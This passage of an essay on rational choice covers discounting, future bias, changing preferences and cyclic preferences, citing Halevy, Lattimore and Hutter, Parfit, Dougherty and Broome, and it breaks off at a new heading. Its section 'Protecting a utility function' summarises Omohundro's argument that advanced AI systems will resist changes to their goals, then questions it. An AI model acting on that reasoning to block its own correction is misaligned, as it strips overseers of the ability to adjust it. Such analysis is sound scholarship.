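Each student filled in lists of choices between $100 and a sum one week later that ranged from $99 to $110. The sum at which a student switched to the later payment showed how much she required in order to wait. In week 0, one list offered the $100 at once and another offered it in week 4. In week 4, the students filled in a new list that offered the $100 at once, without seeing their old answers. A student's answers were stationary if she required the same amount on both week 0 lists, time-invariant if she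 required the same amount for an immediate $100 in week 0 and in week 4, and time-consistent if her week 0 and week 4 answers about payments in weeks 4 and 5 matched.

A coin toss in week 4 decided which of those last two answers would count towards payment. Because students might have repeated an answer to hedge against the coin toss, Halevy ran a second experiment with a five-week gap, in which only the later answer counted and students didn't know beforehand that they would choose again. The results were similar:

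| Properties of the student's answers | First experiment (117 students) | Second experiment (59 students) |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 35% | 37% |
| Time-invariant only | 10% | 10% |
| Stationary only | 21% | 20% |
| Time-consistent only | 13% | 5% |
| None | 21% | 27% |

In the first experiment 48% of the students were time-consistent, and in the second 42% were. If we ignore differences of $1, which could arise from indifference, these figures rise to 60% and 56%. The hyperbolic chooser belongs among those who were only time-invariant, but just three students in the first experiment and five in the second were time-invariant and less patient about immediate payments than about distant ones. Twenty-five of the 61 inconsistent students in the first experiment gave stationary answers, so a single round of questions would not have revealed their inconsistency.

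The lists could have missed someone as impatient as the chooser with the 0.25 formula. She would want $275 in a week to give up $100 now, and about $122 in five weeks to give up $100 in four. Since the lists stopped at $110, she would have taken every earlier payment and counted as having all three properties. But only three students in the first experiment took every earlier payment.

Some of the measured inconsistency may have come from unexpected cash shortages. Twenty-five students in the first experiment took every immediate payment on at least one list, and only four of them were time-invariant. Halevy suggests that such students may have been short of cash. A student who unexpectedly runs out of money by week 4 has learned something since week 0, so her change of mind need not be time-inconsistent in the relevant sense.

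Money may also be a poor stand-in for what people get out of it. Halevy notes that Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger found people to be time-consistent about money but not, on average, about effort. Halevy attributes the difference to their design, in which people made their first decisions about effort in the laboratory and their later ones online.

### Agents whose discounting changes with age

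Samuelson's weights depend only on delay. Lattimore and Hutter, who study artificial agents, let them depend on the agent's age as well, so that an agent could become more or less patient as it gets older. They consider an agent that receives a reward at each step and chooses a policy to maximise the weighted sum. Write d(k, t) for the weight that the agent at age k gives to a reward at time t. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if, for each age k, there is a constant αₖ such that

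d(k, t) = αₖ · d(1, t) for every t from k onwards.

In other words, its weights for the remaining dates at any age must be its original weights multiplied by a single number.

One direction of the proof is easy, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number multiplies the value of every policy by that number, so the best policy stays the best. For the other direction, suppose that the ratio between the weights of two dates changes as the agent ages. Suppose also that the agent can have one reward on the first date or another on the second, with sizes that make the young agent indifferent. The older agent will strictly prefer one of them. A small enough increase in the other reward makes the young agent plan to take it but leaves the older agent's preference unchanged, so the agent will abandon its plan.

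To apply the test to the two payments, compare the weights for days 30 and 31 as seen from day 0 with the weights for the same days as seen from day 30:

| Rule for the weights | Weights seen from day 0 | Weights seen from day 30 | Multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, losing 10% per day of delay | 0.042, 0.038 | 1, 0.9 | 23.6, 23.6 |
| Hyperbolic in the delay | 0.118, 0.114 | 1, 0.8 | 8.5, 7 |
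| Hyperbolic in the calendar date | 0.118, 0.114 | 0.118, 0.114 | 1, 1 |
| Equal until day 60, then zero | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Equal for 31 days from today, then zero | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, none |

The second and fifth rules fail. The second and third use the same curve and give the same weights on day 0, so agents using them would answer any question asked that day the same way. But the third rule attaches each weight permanently to a date. On day 30 an agent with this rule still compares 11.76 with 12.57, and it waits for the $110 as planned.

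Any weights fixed to calendar dates pass the test. Weights that depend only on delay pass only if they are geometric, meaning that each weight is the same fraction of the one before it, because moving on by one day must multiply every weight by the same number. This is Strotz's result for discrete time.

The fifth rule can be disastrous. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that can stop at any step t and collect a reward of t/(t + 1), which is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second and 3/4 at the third. The agent cares equally about the present step and the next one, and not at all about anything later. At every step it plans to stop at the next one, where the reward is slightly larger, so it never stops and collects nothing. Game-playing programs that look a fixed number of moves ahead discount this way, although Lattimore and Hutter observe that serious trouble seems rare, probably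 because few games have rewards like these. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) avoids the problem by giving its agents a fixed finite lifetime, as in the fourth rule.

An agent that follows the third rule becomes more patient with age. When it is new, it discounts by 20% between day 0 and day 1, but when day 30 arrives, it discounts by less than 3% between day 30 and day 31. There can be a good reason for this. Suppose the agent discounts only because it might not survive, and it doesn't know how dangerous its surroundings are. With suitable starting beliefs, its chance of surviving D days is 1/(1 + 0.25D). If it is still alive on day 30, it has evidence that its surroundings are fairly safe, and it should put its chance of surviving one more day at 8.5/8.75, or 97%. The $110 is then worth about $107 to it, so it waits. Ahmed points out that earlier work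 on unknown risks of death sometimes missed this and wrongly inferred a reversal from the hyperbolic curve.

### Planning around a later self

Strotz describes two ways that someone who discounts inconsistently, and knows it, can prepare for her change of mind. One is precommitment: removing a future option, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast, or attaching a penalty to it. Strotz chose to have his salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner. The chooser with the vouchers would pay up to 81 cents on day 0 for a $110 voucher that she could not exchange. The other way, which Strotz calls consistent planning, is to choose the best plan among those she knows she will follow.

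Lattimore and Hutter treat consistent planning as a game between the agent's successive selves, each of which controls one step. In their example, the agent can take a reward of 4 at once or carry on. If it carries on, it gets 1 immediately, and at the second step it can either take 3 or wait, which gives it 1 then and 3 at the third step. The first self gives the three steps weights of 2, 1 and 2. By those weights, taking the 4 is worth 8, carrying on and taking the 3 is worth 5, and carrying on and waiting is worth 9, so the first self would prefer to carry on and wait. But the second self gives the second and third steps weights of 3 and 1, and will take the 3 because that scores 9 against 6 for waiting. Carrying on would therefore be worth only 5 to the first self, so it should take the 4, which is worth 8.

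Lattimore and Hutter prove that, under mild conditions, there is always a policy from which no single self would want to depart, but there may be more than one. The agent that never stopped has two. Its selves can agree to stop at odd-numbered steps or at even-numbered ones, and the first self prefers the even-numbered agreement, under which it waits one step and collects 2/3. Lattimore and Hutter consider this ambiguity another reason to give agents time-consistent weights. Small departures from such weights are fairly harmless, because the agent's loss, as its first self measures it, has an upper bound that shrinks as the differences between its weights at different ages shrink.

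### Whether nearness alone is a reason

None of this settles whether an agent should discount at all. People often want money sooner for reasons unrelated to time itself. Ahmed mentions that they can invest it, may expect to be richer later and need it less, and might die before it arrives. Pure time preference, which does not depend on such reasons, is a preference for less well-being sooner over more later when both are certain.

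The philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that "mere difference of priority and posteriority in time" is not a reasonable ground for caring more about one moment than another. John Rawls later adopted this principle in *A Theory of Justice*. The economist Frank Ramsey also wanted to weight all dates equally. Strotz objected that equal weighting makes no sense when a limited stock must last for infinitely many generations, because each generation's equal share would be nothing. But this objection doesn't apply to one person planning a finite life.

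Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, reconstructs the main argument against pure time preference in two steps. The first is that rational preferences don't respond to arbitrary differences, and the second is that whether a pleasure comes soon or late is arbitrary. Followers of David Hume reject the first step because they think basic preferences need no reasons, although they can still criticise preferences that contradict one another or rest on false beliefs. Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer one's own lesser good to one's greater. Strotz suggested that people who find all discounting foolish had such strict training as children that their tastes changed.

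Opponents can reply that this defence permits too much. Podgorski imagines Garfield, who hates pain on Mondays so much that he would rather have an operation without anaesthetic on a Tuesday than with anaesthetic on a Monday. No dealer can exploit him as time passes, because his preference depends on the day of the week. If basic preferences need no reasons, his is as rational as anyone's. Derek Parfit thought preferences like this so clearly irrational that we should reject any theory that allows them. A Humean can answer that Garfield is unfortunate and will suffer more than he needs to, but is coherent. So the two sides disagree about whether rationality requires more than coherence.

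But Parfit suggested that a person may have a reason to care less about her distant future, because as her memories fade and her character changes, she has fewer psychological connections to her later self. Ahmed argues that this reason supports the wrong kind of discounting. Suppose half of someone's concern for her future rests on memories, of which she loses 50% a day, and half on character traits, of which she loses 20% a day. The traits make up a growing share of the connections that remain, so the overall rate of loss falls. She discounts by about 32% between the first day ahead and the second, but by 28% between the second and the third. If she applies the same rule tomorrow, a dealer can exploit her.

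Podgorski doubts that weaker connections justify discounting at all. He imagines that Jekyll needs both a painful operation and a pill that will take away his memories and alter his personality for a day. The operation will last one hour if he has it before taking the pill, and two hours if he has it while the pill is working. If the strength of connections determined how much his pain should matter to him, Jekyll could have good reason to choose the two-hour operation, but Podgorski thinks he should clearly choose the shorter one.

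Ahmed's exploitation argument also needs time invariance, which he calls stationarity. Someone who grows more patient at the right rate can't be exploited, but Ahmed asks why how long she has already lived should affect how much she cares about her future. The agent facing an unknown danger has an answer, because its survival so far is evidence about the danger, but it doesn't have a pure time preference. Podgorski replies that a change of preference can be permissible even if no reason requires it. People come to care more about family and less about career, and few of us call them irrational, although a dealer who knew of the change in advance could profit from that too.

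Exploitable preferences are also not obviously irrational. Podgorski reports an objection from the philosophers Isaac Levi and Brian Hedden, who point out that the victim never controls both decisions at once. If she did, she would accept the first offer and refuse the second. Richard Pettigrew adds that she may have no better set of preferences to adopt. If she stopped discounting, the dealer could not exploit her, but she would sometimes make worse choices by her present standards, such as waiting a month for ten units of pleasure when she could have five now.

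These replies are a problem for the common view in economics that people may discount the future, but only at a constant rate. Callender (2023), in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, concedes that stationarity has little intuitive appeal of its own, but derives it from two premises suggested by neutrality between times. But a strict neutralist would say that the constant rate should be zero. *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias* argues that Callender's case best supports the conclusion that anyone who permits a preference for the near should also permit the time-inconsistent kind.

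Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, go further and argue that a fully forward-looking person must be time-inconsistent. Such a person cares about her overall well-being on every future day, including how she will then feel about the days still to come. Suppose she gives her well-being tomorrow a weight of 0.4, the day after 0.4², and so on. A pleasure two days away then counts twice, with a weight of 0.16 directly and another 0.16 through its effect on tomorrow's well-being. The weights for pleasures today, tomorrow and the day after are therefore 1, 0.4 and 0.32. She would take $100 today over $130 tomorrow, by 100 to 52, but she would rather have $130 in two days than $100 tomorrow, by 41.6 to 40. When tomorrow comes, she will change her mind and take the $100. If she cared only about today's pleasure and tomorrow's overall well-being, the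 weights would be 1, 0.4 and 0.16, and she would keep to her plans.

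## The patient and the nobleman: evaluations that change with time

The hyperbolic chooser reverses her ranking as a reward comes near. In two cases from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), people instead change their rankings because an event has passed or because they have grown older.

In the first, a patient wakes up in hospital. His surgery is painful and done without an anaesthetic because he has to cooperate with the surgeon. Afterwards, the staff give each patient a drug that erases their memory of the last few hours. A nurse tells him that he either had a ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation later today, but she can't remember which. Parfit writes that in this position he would be greatly relieved to learn that he had already suffered for ten hours.

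Two days earlier, when both operations were in the future, the patient would have preferred the one-hour operation. Putting dates on the outcomes doesn't remove the reversal, because "ten hours yesterday" and "one hour today" already refer to particular days. In Halevy's terms, he is time-invariant, because he always prefers past pain to future pain, but he isn't time-consistent.

Philosophers call this preference for pains to be in the past and pleasures in the future "future bias". It seems harmless because nobody can choose what has already happened to them.

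### Two pills and an extra minute

Dougherty (2011), in *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass*, describes a case in which future bias affects the choices of someone who is also averse to risk. A risk-averse person will accept a slightly worse average to narrow the gap between a gamble's good and bad results. He might, for example, swap an even chance of $20 or nothing for an even chance of $10.90 or $8.90.

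On Monday, a patient learns that he will have one of two courses of surgery, and he thinks them equally likely. The early course is four painful hours on Tuesday and one on Thursday. The late course is three painful hours on Thursday. He will forget each operation afterwards, and he knows from the start that he will get two offers:

1. On Monday, he can take a pill that cuts Thursday's pain by 29 minutes if he is on the early course and adds 31 minutes if he is on the late one. The two courses would have meant five hours of pain and three. With the pill, they mean 4 hours 31 minutes and 3 hours 31 minutes. The gap halves at the cost of one extra minute on average, so he takes it.
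2. On Wednesday, he doesn't know whether he had surgery the day before, and he no longer cares. Thursday now holds 31 minutes of pain if he is on the early course and 3 hours 31 minutes if he is on the late one. A second pill adds 30 minutes to the first figure and takes 30 minutes off the second. It narrows the gap without changing the average, so he takes it too.

Whichever course he is on, the two pills together give him one more minute of pain and nothing in return.

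To put numbers on his preferences, suppose that he squares the hours of pain that matter to him under each course and takes the average. On Monday all the pain matters, but on Wednesday only Thursday's does. Lower scores are better:

| Pills he takes | Total pain, early course | Total pain, late course | Score on Monday | Score on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 h | 3 h | 17.00 | 5.00 |
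| Monday's only | 4 h 31 min | 3 h 31 min | 16.38 | 6.32 |
| Wednesday's only | 5 h 30 min | 2 h 30 min | 18.25 | 4.25 |
| Both | 5 h 1 min | 3 h 1 min | 17.13 | 5.07 |

On each day, he does better by taking that day's pill, whatever he does on the other day. So he takes both pills even if he foresees the result, although both days' scores are worse with two pills than with none. Dougherty points out that this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties who each choose what is best for themselves both end up worse off. Here the two parties are the same man on different days. On each day he maximises expected utility and satisfies all four axioms, but his utility function changes between the two days.

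### Which attitude is at fault

Future bias and risk aversion together lead to a sure loss, but this doesn't show which of them is irrational. *Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?* also treats the combination as impermissible, which leaves that question open. Dougherty tentatively blames future bias, and doubts that anyone could really be indifferent between a root canal in one minute and one that is already over.

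Preston Greene and Meghan Sullivan, who also oppose future bias, object to Dougherty's argument. The squares in the table make two hours of pain four times as bad as one, but Greene and Sullivan think that twice as much pain is only twice as bad, and that a rational person would value it accordingly. If so, the pills exploit only people who are already irrational about risk. Podgorski replies that the numbers may just summarise how the patient chooses under uncertainty, without measuring how bad he thinks each pain is. On this constructivist reading of utility, the patient has made no mistake about pain.

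Christian Tarsney found a way for future bias to affect choices without aversion to risk, and Podgorski turns it into a case of exploitation. A demon is giving Tim thousands of identical shocks. Early on, the demon offers to make the next three painless in return for two extra shocks several days later. Tim accepts because all five shocks are in the future and two are better than three. Before the two extra shocks, the demon gives him another choice. If Tim shocks himself once more, the demon will send instructions back in time to set the number of earlier shocks at 10,000. If he refuses, the number will be 10,005. Tim no longer cares about past shocks, so he refuses. He suffers 10,004 painful shocks in all, when he could have suffered 10,001. Without a time machine, the case works only under evidential decision theory, a disputed theory that recommends the act you would be most glad to learn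 you had chosen.

One objection is that rationality may not forbid losses that come from a change of preference. Dougherty replies that people who become more conservative with age no longer endorse their earlier politics, whereas the patient thinks his preference is appropriate on both days. Podgorski develops this reply, arguing that future bias commits someone now to endorsing the same bias later, and that it is irrational to endorse a pattern of preferences that makes one exploitable.

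However, it is hard to say what "endorse" means here. It can't mean believing that the later preference is rational, because someone could have good evidence for that belief even if it were false. It also can't mean wanting to have the later preference, because on Monday the patient would be better off by his own standards if he were going to refuse Wednesday's pill.

### Regret and arbitrary differences

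In *Against Time Bias* (2015), Greene and Sullivan argue that anyone who rejects a bias towards the near future should also reject future bias. One of their arguments concerns regret, which they define as preferring to have done otherwise. They assume that a well-informed person may rationally choose an option she knows she will never regret over one she knows she will regret.

Jack has won a restaurant meal that he can take on any night of the week. If he goes on Monday, he will wish on Tuesday that the meal were still to come. To avoid regret, he must wait until the last night, although the meal will be no better then. Billy can have two cookies now or one later. Once he has eaten two, he will wish he had one to look forward to, so to avoid regret he must choose the one cookie later. Greene and Sullivan think both plans are absurd.

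Bnefsi replies in *Future Bias and Regret* that Jack's regret will last only until the end of the week, when the meal would be in the past whichever night he had picked. Such brief regret is too little reason to rearrange his plans. Billy will also regret choosing the single cookie if he could have put it off for longer, so he can't escape regret and should take the two. Podgorski adds that someone who picks a worse pleasure because it is later will regret the choice at once, while both pleasures are still ahead. If all the nights are equally good, waiting for the last one isn't clearly irrational. The argument from regret therefore looks weak.

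Sullivan's book *Time Biases* argues against future bias using the argument from arbitrariness that critics also use against discounting. Defenders of future bias need to explain why it matters whether a pain is past or future. They can't just appeal to our control over the future, because we also look forward to pleasures that we don't control. Some appeal to the nature of time, but on one leading view the past is real and the future isn't, which seems to favour having pleasures in the past.

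Podgorski also imagines a patient who can either have a one-hour operation tomorrow or travel back to the Middle Ages for a two-hour one. She should surely choose tomorrow's, even though the other would be in the past. So what matters to her seems to be whether she has yet to live through the pain, and Podgorski finds no convincing reason why that should matter either. Followers of Hume will say she needs no reason to care about it.

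In *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, Dougherty also argues that a rational person must trade off pain against other goods at the same rate whether the pain is past or future. A defender of future bias is unlikely to accept this, since someone who cares less about past pain will naturally give up less to have avoided it.

### How common the bias is

Critics have also argued that future bias looks arbitrary because people have it only about their own pleasures and pains. In a 2008 study by Caruso, Gilbert and Wilson, participants thought they should get 60% more money for dull work they had yet to do than for the same work already done, but the timing didn't affect how much they thought a stranger should get.

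Greene, Latham, Miller and Norton tested this more directly in *Hedonic and Non-Hedonic Bias Toward the Future*. They divided 813 people in the United States into eight groups, four of which imagined an astronaut who can't remember whether the ship has already served a particular meal, either a favourite or a much disliked one. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral and higher numbers meant more future bias, the average answer about the meals was 5.76 when participants imagined themselves as the astronaut and 4.87 when the astronaut was someone called Freddie. Most participants were future-biased about Freddie's meals as well as their own. The researchers suggest that people put themselves in Freddie's place, which is harder to do with an anonymous stranger.

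Parfit's patient prefers ten hours of past pain to one hour of future pain. Greene, Latham and colleagues (2021), in *On Preferring that Overall, Things are Worse*, tested the same ratio on 302 people, who compared ten meals in the past with one tomorrow:

| Meal | People | Future-biased | Opposite preference | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own disliked meal | 88 | 62.5% | 18.2% | 19.3% |
| Freddie's disliked meal | 70 | 77.1% | 12.9% | 10.0% |
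| Own favourite meal | 70 | 12.9% | 65.7% | 21.4% |
| Freddie's favourite meal | 74 | 16.2% | 64.9% | 18.9% |

Most people would rather have had ten bad meals than have one to come, as Parfit predicted. But most would also rather have had ten good meals than have one to come, so they gave past pleasures some weight. This difference gives the critics a new argument. If experiences mattered less because they were past, it is hard to see why this would be so much more true of bad meals than of good ones.

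These preferences also depend on how the question is asked. In the two studies above, people rated their agreement with statements such as "I would prefer to learn that my most disliked meal was dispensed yesterday". In *Why are people so darn past biased?*, the same four researchers gave 101 people a slider from yesterday to tomorrow. Of those asked about a single disliked meal, 69.4% preferred it to be in the future. For the favourite meal, 67.3% were future-biased, much as in the earlier studies.

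The researchers suspected that the slider made people feel they were choosing when the meal would happen, and that people chose the future because they might still be able to make a future meal less bad. *Capacity for Simulation and Mitigation Drives Hedonic and Non-Hedonic Time-Biases* (2021) found no sign that people had specific tricks in mind, such as saving some of today's food, but it did find support for a more general habit of treating future events as open to change. If so, the slider answers reflect hope of a milder meal and don't show that people like having unpleasant things ahead of them.

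Whether people will remember an event also affects their preferences. Parfit's patient will never remember his operation, but the meal studies left open whether people would remember the meals. *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory* (Shardlow, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which most adults preferred ten painful events in the past to one in the future if they would never remember the past ones. If the memories would return, there was no clear preference.

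In their first experiment, with 325 people, Shardlow and colleagues compared one hour of pain that the patient would remember with ten hours that he would not. When people imagined waiting for news of a treatment that was already over, 41% hoped for the ten forgotten hours, compared with about 14% when the treatment was still to come. So some people who seem to care about past pain may instead care about having to remember it, and surveys in which the pain would be remembered may understate future bias.

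### The nobleman and his wife

Parfit's other case concerns a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of the man asking for her consent as someone else.

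The nobleman expects his ideals to change. If he expected only to learn more about farming, his older self might choose differently with the same utility function. Unlike the patient, he rejects in advance the ranking he will later have, so the argument about endorsing both preferences doesn't apply to him.

Suppose the young man values giving the land away 10 units more than keeping it, and the older man will value keeping it 6 units more than giving it away. Should the decision follow the young man's ranking or the older man's?

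In *Reasons without Persons* (2015), Brian Hedden argues that what it is rational for someone to do at a given moment depends only on his state of mind at that moment, a view called time-slice rationality. On this view, the young man may sign, and the older man may try to get the land back. The young man should treat his later wishes much as he would treat another person's, predicting them and, if he cares about them, respecting them. If he pays one lawyer to draw up the document and later pays another to contest it, he has wasted money but never chosen irrationally. Likewise, the patient may take both pills. Dougherty accepts that this would follow if a person at different times were several agents, but finds that picture of a person implausible.

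Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes instead that we decide by a weighted average of the utilities of our past, present and future selves. If the nobleman weights his two selves equally, signing averages 5 and keeping the land averages 3. If he weights them by how long each will last, say ten years for the socialist and thirty for the landowner, signing averages 2.5 and keeping the land averages 4.5.

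This answer depends on having a common scale for the two selves. The axioms leave the unit of each utility function arbitrary, so they don't determine whether the older man's 6 should be a 12, which would reverse the equal-weight result. The weights must also stay fixed over time. If each self gives three quarters of the weight to his own values, the young man will sign the document and the older man will try to revoke it. With fixed, equal weights, the method works well for the patient with the pills. His average score over the two days is lowest, at 11.00, if he takes neither pill. It is 11.10 if he takes both and higher still if he takes only one, so he refuses both and avoids the extra minute.

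A third answer is that people should carry out their earlier plans, even if they would choose differently when starting afresh. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice. The patient could resolve on Monday to refuse both pills and keep to that on Wednesday, and he would do better by both days' scores than if he took both. But the plan he likes best on Monday is to take the first pill and refuse the second, which is the worst plan by Wednesday's score. A duty to carry out any earlier plan would require him to follow Monday's preferences and ignore Wednesday's.

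It would do the same to the older nobleman, who by his own values gains nothing from keeping to the plan. We may side with the young man only because we admire his ideals. If a young landowner bound himself never to free his serfs and later came to think serfdom wrong, few of us would want him to keep that commitment. The wife's position differs because she made a promise. Parfit suggests that she may feel bound to the young man she made it to, and think that the older man can't release her. But that concerns what she owes her husband, and doesn't show that he would be irrational to change his mind.

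### Protecting a utility function

The nobleman does what Steve Omohundro expects advanced AI systems to do. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argues that a system with a utility function will usually try to prevent changes to that function, because it judges them by the function it has now. For example, a system whose goal is to collect books can foresee that if it were altered to enjoy burning them, it would destroy books, an outcome it now ranks very low. Suppose that, by its present utility function, its future actions would be worth 10 if it kept its goal and 2 if it did not. It should then accept any loss of less than 8 to prevent the change.

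Omohundro allows for exceptions. A system might change its utility function because it values having a different one for its own sake, because its present one takes too many resources to store, or because the change would help it in dealings with others. For example, it might make itself value revenge to deter attackers.

However, the four axioms don't require values to stay fixed. They constrain how an agent ranks prospects at one time, so an agent that collects books on Monday and burns them on Tuesday can satisfy the axioms on both days. Omohundro's conclusion needs further assumptions: that the agent foresees the change, that it can prevent it without giving up too much else, and that its present concern for the books doesn't depend on what it will want later. Where these hold, resisting the change does follow from maximising expected utility. But an agent whose values change in a way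 it can't foresee or control doesn't violate any of the axioms.

The last assumption can fail even for an agent that sees the change coming. Parfit distinguishes desires that are conditional on their own persistence from those that aren't. Someone who orders dessert for tomorrow usually wants it only if he will still like it then, and he wouldn't pay to stop his tastes from changing. The nobleman wants the peasants to have the land whether or not he goes on wanting them to have it. An agent with only conditional desires of this kind could let others alter its goals and still satisfy every axiom.

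## Maurice's holidays: which differences may matter

An agent's preferences can also go in a circle at a single moment. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome gives the example of Maurice, who is choosing a holiday. Between Rome and home, he chooses home, because sightseeing bores him. Between Rome and mountaineering, he chooses Rome, because mountaineering frightens him. But between mountaineering and home, he chooses mountaineering. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, explains that Maurice thinks it would be cowardly to turn down mountaineering to stay at home, but cultured to turn it down for Rome.

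Maurice prefers home (H) to Rome (R), Rome to mountaineering (M), and mountaineering to home, so H ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H. As with the three shirts, adding dates can't remove this cycle, because he can hold all three preferences at once about the same week in August.

However, Maurice can say that staying at home is two different outcomes. Staying at home instead of going to Rome is pleasant, but staying at home instead of mountaineering makes him look like a coward. His ranking is then

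home instead of Rome ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home instead of mountaineering,

which is not a cycle. For example, home might be worth 3 to him, Rome 2 and mountaineering 1, with 2.5 taken off whenever he looks cowardly. The two ways of staying at home are then worth 3 and 0.5.

This description also helps when Maurice must choose from all three options at once. Levy points out in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* that someone with cyclic preferences can't make a satisfying choice in this case, because whichever option he picks, he prefers another. If staying at home still looks cowardly when Rome is available too, Maurice values home at 0.5, Rome at 2 and mountaineering at 1, so he goes to Rome.

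### The same excuse for everyone

Filipović compares Maurice with Herb, an investor whose only aim is a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault shares, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He likes Fiat when the alternative is Renault but hates it when the alternative is Volkswagen. Herb seems much less reasonable than Maurice, but he can remove the cycle in his preferences the same way, by splitting "Fiat" as Maurice splits "home".

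As Thoma's example of a, b and c showed, describing each option together with its alternative removes any such cycle. It also gives us a utility function, however many options there are. If someone chooses once from each pair, each outcome appears in only one comparison, so we can assign 1 to each outcome she chose and 0 to each one she rejected.

Herb's case shows why Tversky called a theory with this much freedom descriptively and normatively empty. The theory doesn't help us predict how Herb will choose between Fiat and Volkswagen until we have seen him do so, and afterwards it gives us no grounds for criticising him.

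### Broome's argument against moderate Humeans

In *Can a Humean be moderate?*, Broome (1993) used this problem to attack a view of rationality named after David Hume. He defines a Humean as someone who believes that no preference can be irrational on its own, not even Hume's example of preferring the destruction of the world to the scratching of a finger. A moderate Humean, unlike an extreme one, also believes that some combinations of preferences are irrational.

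Moderate Humeans recognise two kinds of irrational combination of preferences. One concerns means and ends. If you prefer the result of one act to the result of another, and don't care about the acts themselves, it is irrational to prefer the second act. The other kind is inconsistency, such as a violation of transitivity, which the axioms of decision theory are meant to rule out.

*What's Special about Humeanism* calls Humeanism "the theory to beat" and says that some form of it seems to underlie the theories of rationality that decision theorists and game theorists use.

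Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, sets out Broome's argument in steps, roughly as follows:

1. Rational preferences are transitive.
2. Maurice's preferences seem rational, but they form a cycle.
3. We can remove the cycle by splitting "home" into two outcomes.
4. If we may split outcomes however we like, any preferences at all can count as transitive, so transitivity requires nothing.
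5. To avoid this, we must either refuse to split some outcomes or require people to be indifferent between some of the outcomes we have split.
6. Either way, we are saying that certain preferences are irrational in themselves, which a moderate Humean can't accept.
7. So a moderate Humean must either become an extreme one or stop being a Humean.

Broome concludes only that the moderate Humean has to allow "any pattern of practical preferences whatsoever", where a practical preference is one between options that a person could have to choose between. Maurice could never have to choose between the two outcomes of mountaineering and staying at home instead of going to Rome, because if he could go mountaineering, staying at home would mean staying at home instead of mountaineering. Transitivity still constrains his preferences between outcomes like these, but Broome thinks this is too little to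 keep the moderate position distinct from the extreme one.

### Broome's two remedies

Broome offers two ways to carry out step 5. Both use the idea of a justifier, a difference between outcomes that makes it rational to prefer one of them.

- *The principle of individuation.* We count two outcomes as different only if a justifier distinguishes them.
- *The rational requirement of indifference.* We may split outcomes as finely as we like, but a rational person must be indifferent between any two that no justifier distinguishes.

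If looking cowardly is not a justifier, Maurice is irrational under both the principle of individuation and the requirement of indifference. Under the first, staying home counts as one outcome, so his preferences form a cycle and violate transitivity. Under the second, staying home counts as two outcomes and his ranking is transitive, but he prefers staying home when the alternative is Rome over staying home when the alternative is mountaineering, and he ought to be indifferent between them.

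Mamou takes the principle of individuation to imply that Maurice's two ways of staying at home are the same outcome, but this holds only if cowardice is not a justifier. According to Filipović, Broome thinks that if refusing mountaineering and staying at home really would be cowardly, the cowardice makes staying at home worse, and Maurice has a justifier. If so, both remedies allow his preferences.

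The fruit trader's dates are harder to defend. Suppose that the bare date, apart from anything that happens on it, never justifies a preference. Under the principle of individuation, a banana at time 1 and a banana at time 2 are the same outcome, so the trader's three swaps form a cycle again. Under the requirement of indifference, the dated fruits remain separate outcomes, but she must value each fruit equally at all three times. Her swaps then imply

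apple at time 3 ≻ carrot at time 3 ∼ carrot at time 2 ≻ banana at time 2 ∼ banana at time 1 ≻ apple at time 1,

so she prefers an apple at time 3 to an apple at time 1, which the requirement forbids. The Californian commuter and the coffee drinker are safe, because their reasons are a day's work and a meeting, not the bare date.

Broome regards a justifier as "simply the opposite of a rational requirement of indifference", so the same people are irrational under both remedies. But under the principle of individuation we have to decide what is worth caring about before we can list a choice's outcomes, whereas under the requirement of indifference we can list them first and judge the preferences afterwards.

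Neither remedy determines whether a date alone can be a justifier. Someone who accepts Broome's remedies can agree with Sidgwick that it can't, and can also call Garfield irrational for his hatred of pain on Mondays. A moderate Humean can't call Garfield irrational, because his preferences are consistent.

### What counts as a justifier

Broome counts a difference as a justifier if it affects how good the outcome is. Filipović argues that this test is hard to apply, and changes the story to show why. Suppose Maurice doesn't worry about being a coward, but knows that if he stays at home he will watch a documentary about mountains. He would feel silly watching it if he had just turned down a mountaineering trip, so he prefers mountaineering to staying at home and has the same cycle of preferences as before.

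Filipović thinks we can't say whether feeling silly makes staying at home worse without first deciding whether it is rational for Maurice to let the feeling matter, which is what the test was supposed to determine. If the feeling counts, we would need to explain why Herb's hatred of buying a Fiat instead of a Volkswagen doesn't. If the feeling doesn't count, Maurice may wonder why he should follow a rule that makes him take a holiday he likes less.

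The two feelings seem different, though. Maurice would spend an evening at home feeling silly, so the feeling is part of what staying at home would be like for him. Herb's only aim is a high return, and Fiat shares will earn the same whether he turned down Renault or Volkswagen to buy them. A moderate Humean can therefore criticise Herb for choosing means badly for his own end, without mentioning transitivity. If Herb thinks turning down Volkswagen makes Fiat shares earn less, he has a false belief, and Hume allowed that a preference based on a false belief can be unreasonable.

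But this answer depends on what Filipović tells us about Herb's aim. If Herb also cared, for its own sake, about never choosing Fiat over Volkswagen, he would not be choosing means badly. We could then call him irrational only by saying that this is not worth caring about.

### Choices that Maurice can never face

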